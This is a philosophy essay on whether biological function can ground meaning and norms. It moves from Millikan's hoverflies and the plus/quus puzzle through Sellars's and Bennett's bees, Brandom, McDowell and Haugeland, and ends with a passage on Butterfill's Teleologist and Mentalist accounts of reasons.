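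Millikan, in *A Bet With Peacocke*, gives an even simpler example of identical twins, one of whom plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of her left hand, while the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the side of her right thumb. If we describe the calluses one by one, they have different functions, since some protect the fingertips and one protects the thumb. But we can also describe the function as a relation, and then every callus has the same one, which is to prevent damage to whatever is just underneath. Selection favoured this relation long before clarinets existed. Millikan thinks that every new response that is adaptive by design and not by luck can also be described in this way, as an instance of a relation that selection favoured in the past.

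Less specialised learning can lead to much stranger purposes. Millikan holds that a circus poodle riding a bicycle, which most people would call unnatural, is balancing on purpose in the biological sense, but making the audience laugh only by accident. Her reason is that the poodle balances by using the general abilities with which dogs have always learned to get their dinner in whatever surroundings they found themselves.

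### From the fly to Clara

Humans, too, must have a finite stock of inborn mechanisms that enable them to learn, form concepts and draw inferences. Millikan argues that when these mechanisms are working, some description of what a person does will give its biological purpose. Countless other descriptions will not, just as describing blinking as pointing at one's navel with one's eyelashes does not give the purpose of blinking. If our ordinary intentions did not appear in the descriptions that give purposes, then belief, desire and inference would lead us to form and carry out intentions only as a by-product of some other function, and Millikan cannot see what that function would be. She concludes that ordinary human intentions are a kind of biological purpose.

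What Clara means by "plus" would then depend on her training in arithmetic and on the evolved rules by which human beings form concepts from training. Other people with the same evolved rules and similar training would mean the same thing. When she forgets to carry the ten and says 115, she fails in her purpose, as the male hoverfly fails in his when he misjudges a turn. Numbers too big for her to add would be like the speeds in the fly's blind spot. She does not respond to them, but her rule need not include the exception "unless the numbers are too big", just as his includes no exception for the blind spot.

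Millikan does not state the evolved rules. For the rat, we can write down the inherited rule and deduce the new purpose from it and the episode with the soap, but nobody can yet write down an inherited rule which, together with Clara's lessons, implies that she should say 125 and not 5. Millikan says that finding the rules is the psychologist's job, and she calls her solution a very rough outline. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, she again grants that we know little about the general principles of conceptual development. The outline may still be enough to answer a sceptic who says there *could* be no fact about what Clara means, because it describes a kind of fact he had not considered. But he also challenged Clara to produce the fact, and she cannot do that yet.

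In a footnote, Millikan replies to people who keep asking how she knows that we don't all mean quus. If we did, she says, then "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the words "we all mean plus", which is what she said. The reply shows that her sentence would be true whichever function we mean. It does not help to identify that function, so the evolutionary story has to do so.

### What counts as an idle clause

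The argument against the quoverfly rule assumes that the exception for speeds between 500 and 510 degrees per second is an addition to a simpler rule. But someone could introduce the word "quurn" to mean turning according to the quoverfly rule. In that vocabulary, the quoverfly rule is short ("quurn!"), and the hoverfly rule needs an extra clause for those speeds. Millikan admits relying on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, or between laws of nature and mere regularities. She says that her job is to solve Kripke's problem, not to defend common-sense ontology.

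This seems fair in the fly's case. The sceptic doubts that there are facts about what people mean, so a naturalist may use other facts about the world in reply. Nothing about the motion of females changes at 500 degrees per second, so the exception is arbitrary in an obvious sense, whatever words we use for it.

The assumption is harder to assess for addition. Two heaps of marbles do not combine into a heap of five when one of them contains 57, and ancestors who learned to expect this would have fared badly if they had met heaps of that size. But some quus-like rule differs from addition only for numbers no ancestor ever met, and learning it would have served them just as well. To exclude that rule, Millikan has to say that it is objectively more complicated than addition. Plus and quus are both functions on numbers, and it is not clear that a distinction drawn from natural laws applies to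 them. She expects the explanation of why our ways of forming concepts succeed to refer to "very deep and general principles of ontology", and much of her solution depends on what these principles turn out to be.

Other critics doubt that history determines a single purpose, even if we ignore artificial properties. Jerry Fodor discusses a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and so eats flies. He supposes, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all and only flies are small, dark and moving. Then snapping at small, dark, moving things was exactly as useful to its ancestors as snapping at flies, and neither description contains an unnecessary clause that we could remove.

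According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading theories have ways to deal with this, but they disagree. On Millikan's theory, the frog's inner state represents frog food. On Karen Neander's, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value and so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. The hoverfly is less difficult for Millikan, since she attributes two rules to the male, one about images and a distal one about females. By the distal rule, a healthy male who chases a bird has made a mistake, but on an approach like Neander's, his visual system may not have misrepresented anything. Evolutionary history can settle whether he made a mistake only once we know which part of that history is relevant.

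### A fly with no ancestors

On Millikan's account, evolutionary history alone explains why a standard applies to an animal. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical copy of Davidson formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman's parts have no selected functions, because no process of selection produced them. If a copy of Clara came about in this way, she would say "125" when asked for 68 + 57, just as Clara would, but on Millikan's account she would not mean plus, and saying "115" would not be a mistake. Many people find this very hard to believe, as they do with Ludwig's person who has existed for five minutes.

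Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in 1700 it was natural to think there could be water without H₂O, but this was impossible because water *is* H₂O. Likewise, if having purposes consists in having a certain kind of history, a Swampman with purposes is impossible, even though it seems possible. David Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but argues that this would not matter because the theory is only about what thoughts are in the actual world. Critics object that someone who admits that thoughts could exist without selection has given up explaining what thought consists in.

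The comparison with water defends the theory against the intuition but gives no independent reason to accept the theory. People accepted that water is H₂O because chemistry explained so much about water. Ryder and colleagues similarly say that Millikan's definition of a function should be judged by the success of the theory of mind and language she builds on it, since she does not offer it as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "function". Conscious experience poses a particular problem for the theory. If it depends only on a creature's present physical state, as many philosophers believe, Swampman can have a sensation of red. Then it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state that could be mistaken.

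Some philosophers think that traits can have functions without an evolutionary history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A newly formed Swamp-hoverfly could then have functions immediately. If he had the blind spot, he would presumably fail to perform one of them, since catching females at those speeds too would help him reproduce. So it may be possible to reject the quoverfly rule without appealing to evolutionary history. According to the encyclopedia, however, Nanay's theory has been heavily criticised.

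### Whether Clara and the fly have purposes in the same sense

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that Millikan's talk of "biological purpose" is probably metaphorical, because nature does not intend anything. Millikan can agree if this means only that nobody designed the fly. But she says that Clara's intention to add is itself a kind of biological purpose, so she cannot treat the fly's purpose as only a metaphor. A metaphor borrowed from human intentions could not explain what human intentions are.

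Fowke suspects that Millikan models the fly's purposes on explicit intentions, because she seems to describe them as just like intentions except that the fly does not represent them. He has no objection to modelling the unfamiliar on the familiar, as physicists once modelled atoms on billiard balls, but says that such a model does not explain how we came to know about billiard balls. Clara is aware that she means to add, while the fly is not aware of his rule, and Fowke finds nothing in Millikan's account to explain the difference. He accepts her theory as a plausible explanation of what gives thoughts their content, but asks for a further account of how we come to know what we are thinking.

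Millikan rejects the demand for awareness as a condition on meaning. She takes Wittgenstein's examples to show that nothing that comes before the mind, whether a picture or a formula, determines its own use. The fact that makes it true that Clara means plus must therefore lie partly outside her consciousness. Fowke agrees, and this seems right, because if no conscious item can fix what Clara means, it is no objection to a theory that it appeals to something else. His objection concerns what remains to be explained.

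The argument that human intentions must be biological purposes also has a gap. The capacity to form intentions may have evolved because forming and executing them was useful, but it does not follow that evolution also fixes what each intention is an intention to do. Hands evolved for grasping, but their evolution does not determine what a pickpocket is trying to grasp. Millikan would answer that particular intentions get their purposes from general mechanisms together with a person's experience, as the rat's aversion to soap does. This reply is coherent, but it again relies on rules of human concept formation that nobody has stated.

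### The rat that starves

If Millikan is right about the animals, the fly has a standard that no designer had to set, and he can fail to meet it even when he does exactly what all hoverflies are disposed to do. Dispositions alone could not provide such a standard. Meeting the standard can also harm the animal, as Millikan stresses. If a hoverfly correctly turns after a passing bird, the bird may notice and eat him when it would otherwise have missed him.

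Her rats can fare just as badly. A rat might eat some corn and then fall ill with an unrelated infection. It should now avoid whatever tastes like corn, according to the rule it inherited, and this becomes one of its purposes. If there is no other food, the rat is working as it should when it refuses the corn and starves, and it can survive only by failing in one of its purposes.

It is hard to find a reason for this rat to refuse the corn. The danger of poison would be one, but this corn is not poisonous. Avoiding such tastes may still be a good policy for rats in general, since food eaten before an illness is often poisonous. The history of the rat's ancestors explains why it should refuse, in the same sense that a healthy heart should beat, but it does not give the rat a reason to go hungry.

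## The dancing bee: whether fitting a pattern amounts to following a rule

A honeybee that has found a good patch of clover flies home and dances. In the dark hive, on the vertical face of the comb, she runs in a straight line while waggling her body, then circles back and runs the line again. The zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered that the line's angle to the vertical matches the angle, as seen from the hive, between the sun and the clover. If the clover lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun, she runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up. She makes longer runs when the flowers are farther away. Other bees crowd round her and then fly out to look for the clover.

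Suppose she dances for the same clover later in the day, when the sun has moved 15 degrees to the right. The clover is now 25 degrees to the right of the sun, so she should run at 25 degrees. If she ran at 40 degrees again, the bees that followed her dance would set off 15 degrees too far to the right.

A honeybee's dances conform to a rule about angles, and a dance that breaks the rule has gone wrong. Millikan's theory of functions can explain why this is an error, because dances at the matching angle led earlier bees to food. A dance is more like speech than a hoverfly's turn is, because one animal produces it and others respond to it. Philosophers have therefore used the bee to ask whether people who use words correctly are doing the same kind of thing as she is.

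### Between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discussed the dance in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). He began with a problem for the idea that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its words. To obey a rule, as a cook obeys a recipe, one has to understand it. A child who learned the word "red" by obeying the rule "call red things 'red'" would therefore already have to understand the language the rule is stated in. To learn that language by obeying its rules, she would have had to understand yet another language, and so on, so nobody could ever learn a first language.

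It is not enough to say that the child conforms to the rules, gradually coming to make the noises they call for and understanding the rules later, if at all. A parked car that rolls down the left-hand side of the road also conforms to a rule. If using a word were just regular behaviour, a child who called a lime "red" would have departed from one regularity and fitted another, and nothing would make this a mistake. The American philosopher Robert Brandom later called the two unsatisfactory views *regulism*, on which all rules are stated rules, and *regularism*, on which they are only regularities.

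Sellars used the bee to show that an animal can make a movement because it belongs to a pattern, without intending the pattern. It is hard to believe that a bee has the whole dance in mind and wiggles in order to complete it, but it is no more plausible that her wiggles just happen to add up to a dance. Sellars proposed an evolutionary explanation, in which earlier bees whose movements formed the pattern helped their colonies survive, and today's bees inherited the tendency to make those movements. The pattern enters this explanation through the actual dances of earlier bees, so we need not suppose that an abstract object causes her movements.

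Sellars called this *pattern-governed behaviour*. Under his later definition, quoted in Akagi's *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (2009), such behaviour exhibits a pattern because "the propensity to emit behavior of the pattern has been selectively reinforced", while contrary propensities have died out. A falling stone accelerates regularly, but its fall is not pattern-governed because nothing has selected the stone for accelerating that way. The chimes of a well-kept clock are pattern-governed because the clock's designer, maker and keeper all make sure it chimes on time. Teachers who praise and correct a child can shape her speech as natural selection shaped the bee's dance.

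The bee, then, does more than conform to the rule about angles. She conforms to it because of a history in which conforming mattered. It is less clear that she follows the rule as a speaker does, and Sellars drew a distinction that bears on this.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Sellars called rules such as "If one has made a promise, one ought to keep it" *ought-to-dos*, or "rules of action". They apply to agents who can act on them because they understand them. He called rules such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" *ought-to-bes*, or "rules of criticism". This one states how clocks should behave, but it is not an instruction to them. Some ought-to-bes also apply to people. For example, one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, although feeling sympathy is not an action. Akagi points out that a clock striking on time is correct in a way, while correctness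 doesn't apply to chalk falling or salt dissolving.

In Sellars's view, the rules that give words their meaning are rules of criticism. They cover three kinds of transition. A person sees a tomato and says, or is ready to say, "That's red." She goes from "That's red" to "That's coloured." And she goes from "I shall leave now" to leaving. A child can learn these transitions before she understands any rule. Her parents understand the rules, and because she ought to respond to red things with "red", they ought to bring this about, just as a clock's keeper ought to wind it. When she has learned enough, she can criticise her own speech and teach others. The regress stops because a learner does not need to obey the rules to meet the standards they set.

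This explains how a child can learn a language from people who already have one, but not how the first speakers learned theirs. Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* describes how creatures without rules might have come to have them. The creatures act together and learn from one another. When they disagree about whether something belongs to a class, they can recognise that at least one of them is not operating properly. On this account, they need not have started with a stated rule.

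When a clock strikes late or a child calls a lime "red", somebody ought to do something about it, but nobody has a duty to see that bees dance at the right angle. If every ought-to-be depends on someone's ought-to-do, the rule about angles is only our way of describing the bees. But if natural selection alone can support an ought-to-be, standards of correctness existed long before anyone could understand one.

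Sellars left his followers room to disagree about this. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions but does not clearly explain what these are. Millikan, who studied with Sellars, thinks that any "crack" in his system is in his treatment of linguistic rules and their relation to thought. O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, uses her remark to explain how she and Brandom could both start from Sellars and reach such different positions.

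Sellars returned to the bees in 1981. According to O'Shea, he described them as makers of cognitive maps, on which an organism locates itself and its behaviour, and said that natural selection could produce such map-makers. He distinguished them from creatures that use logic and can represent things like negation and generality. Jonathan Bennett had already imagined how one might get from map-makers to creatures that use logic.

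### Bennett's imaginary bees

In *Rationality* (1964), Bennett used "rationality" for whatever sharply distinguishes human intellectual abilities from those of all other known species. He started with honeybees, which he took not to be rational, and asked what one would have to add to make them so, rather than starting with human talk and asking what it could lose while remaining rational. In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviews the advantages Bennett saw in this approach: it is easier to know where to begin, features of human speech that matter to us for other reasons are less likely to distract us, and nobody is tempted to settle the question by introspection.

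Bennett said that rules "cover" the dancing of real bees, but that the bees do not dance according to rules they have. To have a rule, a creature must be able to break it, and Bennett did not think that a badly angled dance was enough for this. He added what he called *denial behaviour*, a recognisable performance that a bee gives only when it has just observed a dance, or a flight after a dance, that it knows breaks the rules. If a scout runs at 40 degrees when the clover is at 25, another bee just back from the clover might respond with a special shuffle that bees perform in no other circumstances. An observer would then have evidence that the rule plays a part in the bees' own lives.

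The imaginary bees acquire further abilities as the book goes on:

- They have dances about the past and the future.
- They have dances about danger as well as food.
- Their dances have parts with a constant meaning. All dances about the future share one feature and all dances about food share another, so a bee that knows the rules can produce and understand combinations such as "there was food here" and "there will be danger there".
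- They can challenge a denial. Otherwise the community could lose all its reasons for any claim through a busy afternoon's work "by a single irresponsible bee".
- They can deny that a claim has good support, as well as deny the claim. A bee does this when, and only when, it "knows" that another bee has given a bad reason.

The last ability is very demanding. To recognise a reason as bad, the bee must have some sense that a pattern of reasoning is good or bad in general, not only in the case at hand.

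Bennett stopped when his bees could make both *universal statements*, about all cases of some kind, and *dated statements*, about particular times other than the present. We already judge an animal's behaviour by whether it suits the animal's surroundings and presumed wants. Once bees can generalise and talk about the past, we can also ask whether an act suits something that happened yesterday or something that is always true. Even if nothing in front of it is dangerous, a bee might stay at home because there was a hornet at the clover on two earlier visits and hornets tend to come back.

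Bennett's construction gives a fairly clear idea of what real bees lack, but Dennett thinks it moves too quickly from animals without reasons to animals with them. Bennett had argued that to call the dance a convention is to say that bees have reasons for dancing as they do. He concluded that, since bees have no such reasons, their dances are not literally symbols and do not form a language. Dennett replies that this leaves out behaviour that has a point the animal does not know about. Some gazelles leap high when a predator chases them. The leap shows their strength, and the predator does better to chase a gazelle that cannot leap like that. Neither animal needs to understand this. Dennett calls such a benefit a *free-floating rationale* and says that the gazelle does something for a reason without having a reason for doing it. He adds that young children perform thousands of speech acts,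 or something close to them, before they clearly have reasons for what they say.

Dennett is right that the gazelle's leap needs an explanation in terms of its benefit. But the benefit is an explanatory reason, and the gazelle acts for a reason, in the usual sense, only if it leaps in light of some consideration. Dennett does not claim that the gazelle does this, and he agrees with Bennett that bees are not reasoners.

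Bennett and Dennett disagree about how much such explanations contribute. In a 1983 commentary on Dennett, Bennett allowed that we may explain behaviour by its goal if the explanation unites cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If a fairly narrow range of stimuli turned out to trigger a monkey's leopard alarm, he thought, we should stop explaining the call as a way of avoiding leopards. Dennett objects that Bennett would then have to give up the explanation of the gazelles' leaps too. A mechanical account of what sets off each leap would not explain why gazelles leap at all.

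In a note from 1984, Millikan also agrees with Bennett about bees, provided that having reasons amounts to performing inferences and is what distinguishes rational creatures from others. Although she grounds standards of correctness in natural selection, she does not conclude that the bee has reasons just because it meets such a standard.

### Holding one another to the rules

Brandom finds the missing element in social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score. A person who asserts that there is clover to the east commits herself to what follows from it, such as that someone flying west is not flying towards that clover. Others may ask what entitles her to say so, and may stop relying on her if she has no answer. What her words mean depends on which moves commit her to them and which further moves they commit her to. Dennett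 observes that Bennett's denials anticipated this emphasis on criticism.

*El padre, el hijo y la hija* (2020), the Spanish translation of an essay in which Millikan compares Sellars, Brandom and herself, explains why Brandom speaks of practices rather than conventions. Other philosophers had analysed conventions in terms of their participants' beliefs, reasons and intentions. Brandom cannot start from these, because he thinks that people have them only if they take part in practices of giving and asking for reasons.

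An obvious objection is that holding someone to a rule is just more behaviour. It consists of dispositions to frown at wrong answers, correct them and sometimes punish them. If Clara's own dispositions cannot make it true that she should answer 125, it is hard to see how other people's dispositions to frown at 115 could, since theirs are just as finite and fallible.

Brandom accepts this objection against anyone who equates correct behaviour with behaviour that people do not in fact punish. His own view is that people can punish correctly or incorrectly, and that someone can deserve a penalty but never receive it. He imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. If the others beat offenders with sticks, we can describe the penalty without mentioning norms. But they might instead deprive offenders of the right to attend a festival.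 To understand this penalty, we have to know what people are allowed to do, because an offender might attend even though she has lost the right to. Brandom says that his account explains norms in terms of other norms at every level.

Brandom's reply answers the charge that he has merely replaced one set of dispositions with another, but he can no longer claim to explain norms in terms of something that is not normative. This leaves unexplained how norms arose among animals that had none. The reply resembles the one Kripke called desperate, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, except that Brandom describes in detail how his norms relate to one another.

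*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* reports that the American philosopher John Haugeland had another worry about social norms. He argued that if proper performance is whatever a society endorses, its members can never discover that a proper performance was in error. But when we make claims about independent objects, we want to be able to say that someone performed properly and still got the object wrong. For example, everybody may endorse the claim that the clover is in flower when it has already finished flowering.

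Brandom agrees that the community can be wrong. On his account, each speaker distinguishes what others believe from what she takes to be the case, and she can do so even when everyone else disagrees with her. Philosophers dispute whether this distinction gives us objects that are independent of all of us, or only a way of talking as if there were such objects.

### Justification and biology

John McDowell agrees with Brandom that Millikan's functions leave something out, but he describes what is missing in terms of justification. Sellars had written that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. In *Naturalismo na filosofia da mente*, the Portuguese translation of a 1999 essay, McDowell (2013) extends the point from knowledge to belief, desire and thought in general. If Clara believes that the bank is closed because she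 knows it is Sunday, one belief supports the other, and we understand her by seeing how. The natural sciences explain events by bringing them under laws, not by showing how one thing justifies another.

Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, describes the picture of the world that McDowell opposes as a "Realm of Law" with causes but no purposes or meanings. McDowell calls the attempt to fit thinking and knowing into this realm *restrictive naturalism*. His own *liberal naturalism* denies that the realm of law is all there is to nature. He considers thinking natural because certain animals do it in the course of their lives. He allows that reasons can be causes, but argues that we cannot learn from causal laws what supports what.

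A defender of Millikan could reply that a science of functions is not restricted to laws. The bee's dance has a purpose, so an angle of 40 degrees can be wrong even if a law explains why the bee danced at that angle. The realm of law that Wright describes is therefore too narrow to include even Millikan's kind of biology. But this does not give McDowell what he asks for. A correct dance makes it likely that bees will find clover at 25 degrees, and an observer in the hive could treat the dance as evidence. It does not follow that the bees flying out treat it as evidence, or that anything in the hive corresponds to the difference between good and bad evidence.

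McDowell also accuses Millikan of overlooking the animal that thinks. She holds that an intact mind cannot be rational by itself, because reasoning depends on the world to work properly. *Naturalism—Week 11*, a seminar handout on his essay, includes his complaint that what exercises rationality in her theory is a "head-world system", which "is not the thing that sleeps and walks". He wants to keep the question of how the brain works separate from the question of what it is to have one's mind on something.

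This objection seems weaker. A heart can pump blood only if other organs supply it, but the heart still does the pumping. Likewise, the state of the world could help determine whether someone's thinking is in good order without doing any of her thinking. Millikan attributes the hoverfly's purpose to the fly as well as to the mechanism inside it, and she could say the same of a person.

Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Mind and World* in the London Review of Books, complained that McDowell has to be both a naturalist and a dualist. McDowell can answer that he recognises two ways of understanding one animal, not two parts of it. This position is consistent, but it does not explain how animals that respond to justification could have descended from animals that do not.

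O'Shea suggests that Sellars's heirs do not have to choose between biological representation and norms of reasoning. In his reading of Sellars, a person who sees a red cube has a sensory state that represents the cube because of natural selection, as a bee's states might. She also judges that it is a red cube, and that judgement is subject to the norms of reasoning. Her training also links the words to red cubes, so her use of them maps the world whether or not she thinks of it that way. O'Shea sees no good reason for Brandom to reject the biological part of this account, and he doubts Millikan's grounds for rejecting irreducible norms. He thinks it is harder to explain the norms of reasoning themselves in natural terms.

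### The birds and the striped butterflies

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland argues against biological norms by distinguishing functioning properly as a carrier of information from getting things right. He imagines a species of insect-eating bird that lives among butterflies. Most of the yellow butterflies are poisonous and most of the others are not, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and makes the birds avoid them. A healthy bird, in good light, then rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. According to Haugeland, we have no grounds to say that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. The bird's response can only mean what normally elicits it, which is a yellow butterfly, and there was one in front of it.

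*Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) also reports that, because of a limitation in the mechanism, every healthy bird rejects butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland denies that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since only the normal operation of the mechanism could make yellow its target, and in normal operation it responds to the stripes as well. An individual bird can malfunction by comparison with its species, but in biological terms it makes no sense to say that the whole species is wrong, only that its design has a limitation.

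Millikan's hoverflies with the blind spot are a counterexample to part of this, since even the healthy males all fail in one of their purposes. Similarly, rejecting yellow butterflies helped the birds' ancestors because those butterflies were poisonous, but rejecting striped ones never helped them. Every bird that rejects a striped butterfly therefore goes wrong by the standard that explains why the mechanism exists. Haugeland could still insist that the birds do not mistake the stripes for *yellow*. Millikan might agree, since on her theory the more distal purpose concerns poison.

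Mann and Pain argue that her theory also yields truth and falsity. It starts with a sender and a receiver that have evolved together, such as the dancer and the bees that watch her. They belong to one colony, so they have the same evolutionary interests. The dance is supposed to correspond to where the nectar must be for the watchers' response to succeed in the usual way, and this correspondence is its truth condition. A false dance explains why the bees come back with nothing. The theory can also describe a dance that is true by accident. If a bee with a damaged sense of gravity picks an angle at random and happens to run at 25 degrees, her dance is true even though she is malfunctioning.

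Haugeland thinks that a creature can represent objects only if it is *committed* to certain standards for them. Someone who judges a butterfly to be yellow expects it to have stable features that she can check in several ways, such as by looking at it, comparing it with other things, measuring it with an instrument or having its scales analysed. If the results conflict, she will not accept them all, because she assumes that no real object could fit them all. The birds have a single test, and nothing in Haugeland's story suggests that they would be troubled if another test gave a different result.

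Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never rules out that commitment is itself a matter of function. Trial-and-error learning and cultural evolution are also forms of selection, and they might produce creatures that insist on consistency. This is a fair reply to an argument that biology *cannot* supply the relevant norm. But it only leaves the possibility open, and nobody has yet described a history of selection that would amount to commitment in Haugeland's sense.

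Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, thinks Haugeland draws the line in the wrong place. Because of an optical illusion, she might see ten steps outside her house instead of twelve, and fall. Her eyes and brain would be working as they should, but she would have misrepresented the steps. The bird that rejects a harmless yellow butterfly is in the same position. Toribio calls this *mindless misrepresentation*. She believes theories based on function can account for it, but not for what she calls *cognitive error*, for which a thinker is responsible. For example, a trained logician knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St Louis. If he then asserts that St Louis is larger than London, he should have known better.

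Toribio's argument relies on an idea from Charles Taylor. "I'm sorry" can reconcile two people because of what it means. A loud explosion might also make them forget their quarrel, but it would not mean anything. Taylor thinks that where there is real meaning, we cannot define what is right by what works, and Toribio objects that theories of function do this. Mann and Pain's account suggests an answer. Past successes determine where the nectar should be when a bee dances at a given angle, but the truth of today's dance then helps to explain why today's bees find the nectar. The logician remains a problem, since his assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with any of the three cities.

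It is doubtful, though, that responsibility marks the boundary Toribio wants. She compares mindless misrepresentation to the case of Ngok Keir, a man in Sudan who heard noises in a field of sorghum and threw his fish spear at what he took to be a monkey. He killed a woman who was cutting the crop. The court acquitted him because monkeys often raided the fields there and he did not know she was human. Unlike the bird, Keir inferred from the noise that there was a monkey, and he could tell the court why he thought so. Like the logician, he could give reasons that others might judge to be good or bad, whether or not anyone blamed him for his mistake. Bennett's bees can do this too, once they can challenge each other's reasons.

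## The man who buys lilies: two explanations of why he should

Ngok Keir could tell the court why he threw his spear, and most people can usually say why they acted. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an answer true. Butterfill imagines a man, Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah because he wants to cheer her up. Several facts could count in favour of buying them. Sarah may adore lilies, she may hate them but appreciate any gift of flowers, or they may have some special significance for her.

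Each of these facts would be a normative reason for Ashwin to buy the lilies, but he may not act on all of them, so something must determine which ones he acts on. The Teleologist says the function of his action determines this, and the Mentalist says the contents of his mind do. Both accept that beliefs help to cause actions, and that an explanation by reasons shows why the agent *should* act as he does, given his purpose.

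### Two ways to the same reason

Suppose Ashwin's reason is that Sarah likes lilies. The Teleologist explains what makes this his reason as follows:

1. Ashwin wants to cheer Sarah up.
2. His buying lilies will do this in the normal way only if she likes lilies.
3. So one of his reasons for buying them is that she likes lilies.

The words "in the normal way" matter because the purchase might cheer Sarah up by luck. If she dislikes lilies but the gesture touches her, she will cheer up, but not in the way Ashwin's action is supposed to work.

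The Mentalist has a different second step:

1. Ashwin wants to cheer Sarah up.
2. He acts on the belief that she likes lilies.
3. So one of his reasons for buying them is that she likes lilies.

According to the Mentalist, what justifies the purchase is that Sarah likes lilies, which Ashwin believes. She does not claim that his *having* this belief justifies it. Many other facts might justify the purchase too, but she thinks this one explains what he did because he believed it and acted on it.

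Most people would agree that we cannot explain Ashwin's purchase by something he does not believe. Butterfill points out that this does not make them Mentalists, because Teleologists can also accept that whenever something is Ashwin's reason, he believes it. Teleologists deny only that it is his reason *because* he believes it.

The Teleologist and the Mentalist can each derive the other's second step. Both conclude that Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason for buying them. The Teleologist can then infer that he is acting on the belief that she likes them, and the Mentalist can infer that her liking them is a condition for the purchase to succeed in the normal way. They could therefore agree in every case about which considerations explain what someone did. Similarly, two people can agree about who is king but disagree about whether the coronation made him king or merely celebrated that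 he already was.

They also mean different things when they say that Ashwin should buy lilies. The Teleologist means that buying lilies is the sort of thing that normally achieves Ashwin's purpose. We could find this out without knowing what he regards as a reason, or whether he thinks about reasons at all. The Mentalist means that buying lilies is rational from Ashwin's point of view. Butterfill quotes Donald Davidson's remark that when we study minds, "the norms of the thing observed also enter". A botanist judges a plant by her own standards of evidence, but someone trying to understand Ashwin also has to consider the standards he applies to himself.

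### Why only the Teleologist can define belief by function

For the Teleologist, the further inference from Ashwin's reason to his belief can be valid and also explain what it is for him to have a belief with that content. On a simplified version of Millikan's view, Ashwin believes that Sarah likes lilies if he has a belief that leads to actions which normally succeed only if she likes lilies. One action is not enough to identify the belief, since the same belief might also lead him to plant lilies in her garden or take her to a flower show. Her liking lilies must be a normal condition for the success of all the actions the belief causes.

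The Mentalist cannot define belief like this. She uses Ashwin's beliefs to determine his reasons, so using his reasons to determine what he believes would be circular. She may accept that the Teleologist's inference from reasons to beliefs is valid, and even informative, but she has to explain the contents of beliefs another way.

Butterfill considers whether the Mentalist could avoid this by sorting actions by their purposes, without mentioning the reasons for them, and then defining a belief by what makes actions of that sort succeed. In reply, he describes another man, James, who also buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up, but does so because she likes getting flowers. Suppose she does, but does not like lilies. Then both men succeed, but only Ashwin does so by luck. If we consider only the purpose, however, they have done the same thing, and the same sort of action cannot have succeeded both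 by luck and not by luck. So we have to distinguish the two purchases by the reasons for them, which for the Mentalist means by what the two men believe.

A Teleologist about action does not have to define belief by function, but the option of doing so will appeal to anyone who, like Millikan, hopes to explain the mind in non-mental terms. The Mentalist's explanation of Ashwin's purchase may still be correct, since her explanation of action need not also be a theory of what beliefs are.

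### Millikan: reasons and proper working

Millikan calls explanations by reasons *normalizing explanations*, a term she borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such an explanation presents an action as proper working or a departure from it, and may include the cause of the departure. A cog turns in a calculator because it is carrying one. An outboard motor stalls because dirt from the carburettor has got into a valve. In another of her examples, someone puts soap in the tub of a washing machine instead of the dispenser. The suds rise and trip the switch that cuts off the water, so the machine does not fill properly. She remarks that it would be natural to say the machine thought it was full.

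Millikan thinks that a belief, like this switch, adapts a larger system to some condition, and the system works in the normal way only if the condition holds. Unlike the switch, human beliefs do this by taking part in inferences. When Ashwin combines his belief about Sarah's tastes with his wish to cheer her up and goes to the florist, his practical thinking is working as it should.

On this view, human beings are rational in roughly the way hearts are pumps. Their thinking is supposed to work rationally, but that doesn't mean it usually does. Millikan suggests that there must at least have been a time when reasoning only sometimes succeeded, and cruder mechanisms prevented serious harm when it failed. She also doubts that there are causal laws about reasons in general. People and bats can both catch mosquitoes, but bats can do it in the dark. Similarly, creatures built very differently from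 us might have reasons too, and no single set of physical conditions would have to hold whenever a creature acted on a reason. An explanation by reasons identifies the kind of system that produced the action and its history, without describing the physical process in detail.

This view needs a way to decide which normal conditions are reasons. Presumably the lilies can cheer Sarah up in the normal way only if she can see or smell them, but it would be odd to list that among Ashwin's reasons for buying them. Millikan could answer that a condition is a reason only if it corresponds to a belief that guided the purchase. She would then be using beliefs to pick out reasons, as the Mentalist does, but she could still say that the beliefs get their contents from their functions.

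### Stout: things that happen because they should

The other Teleologist in Butterfill's paper is the philosopher Rowland Stout, who relies on what actions are suited to achieve rather than on their history. In *Things That Happen Because They Should* (1996), Stout says that actions happen because they serve some end, and that we should explain them by facts about the world rather than by beliefs and intentions that merely represent it. If the process that leads Ashwin to buy lilies is suited to cheering Sarah up given that she likes them, then his reason is that she likes lilies. If she had liked only roses, a process that adapted well to her tastes would have led him to buy roses.

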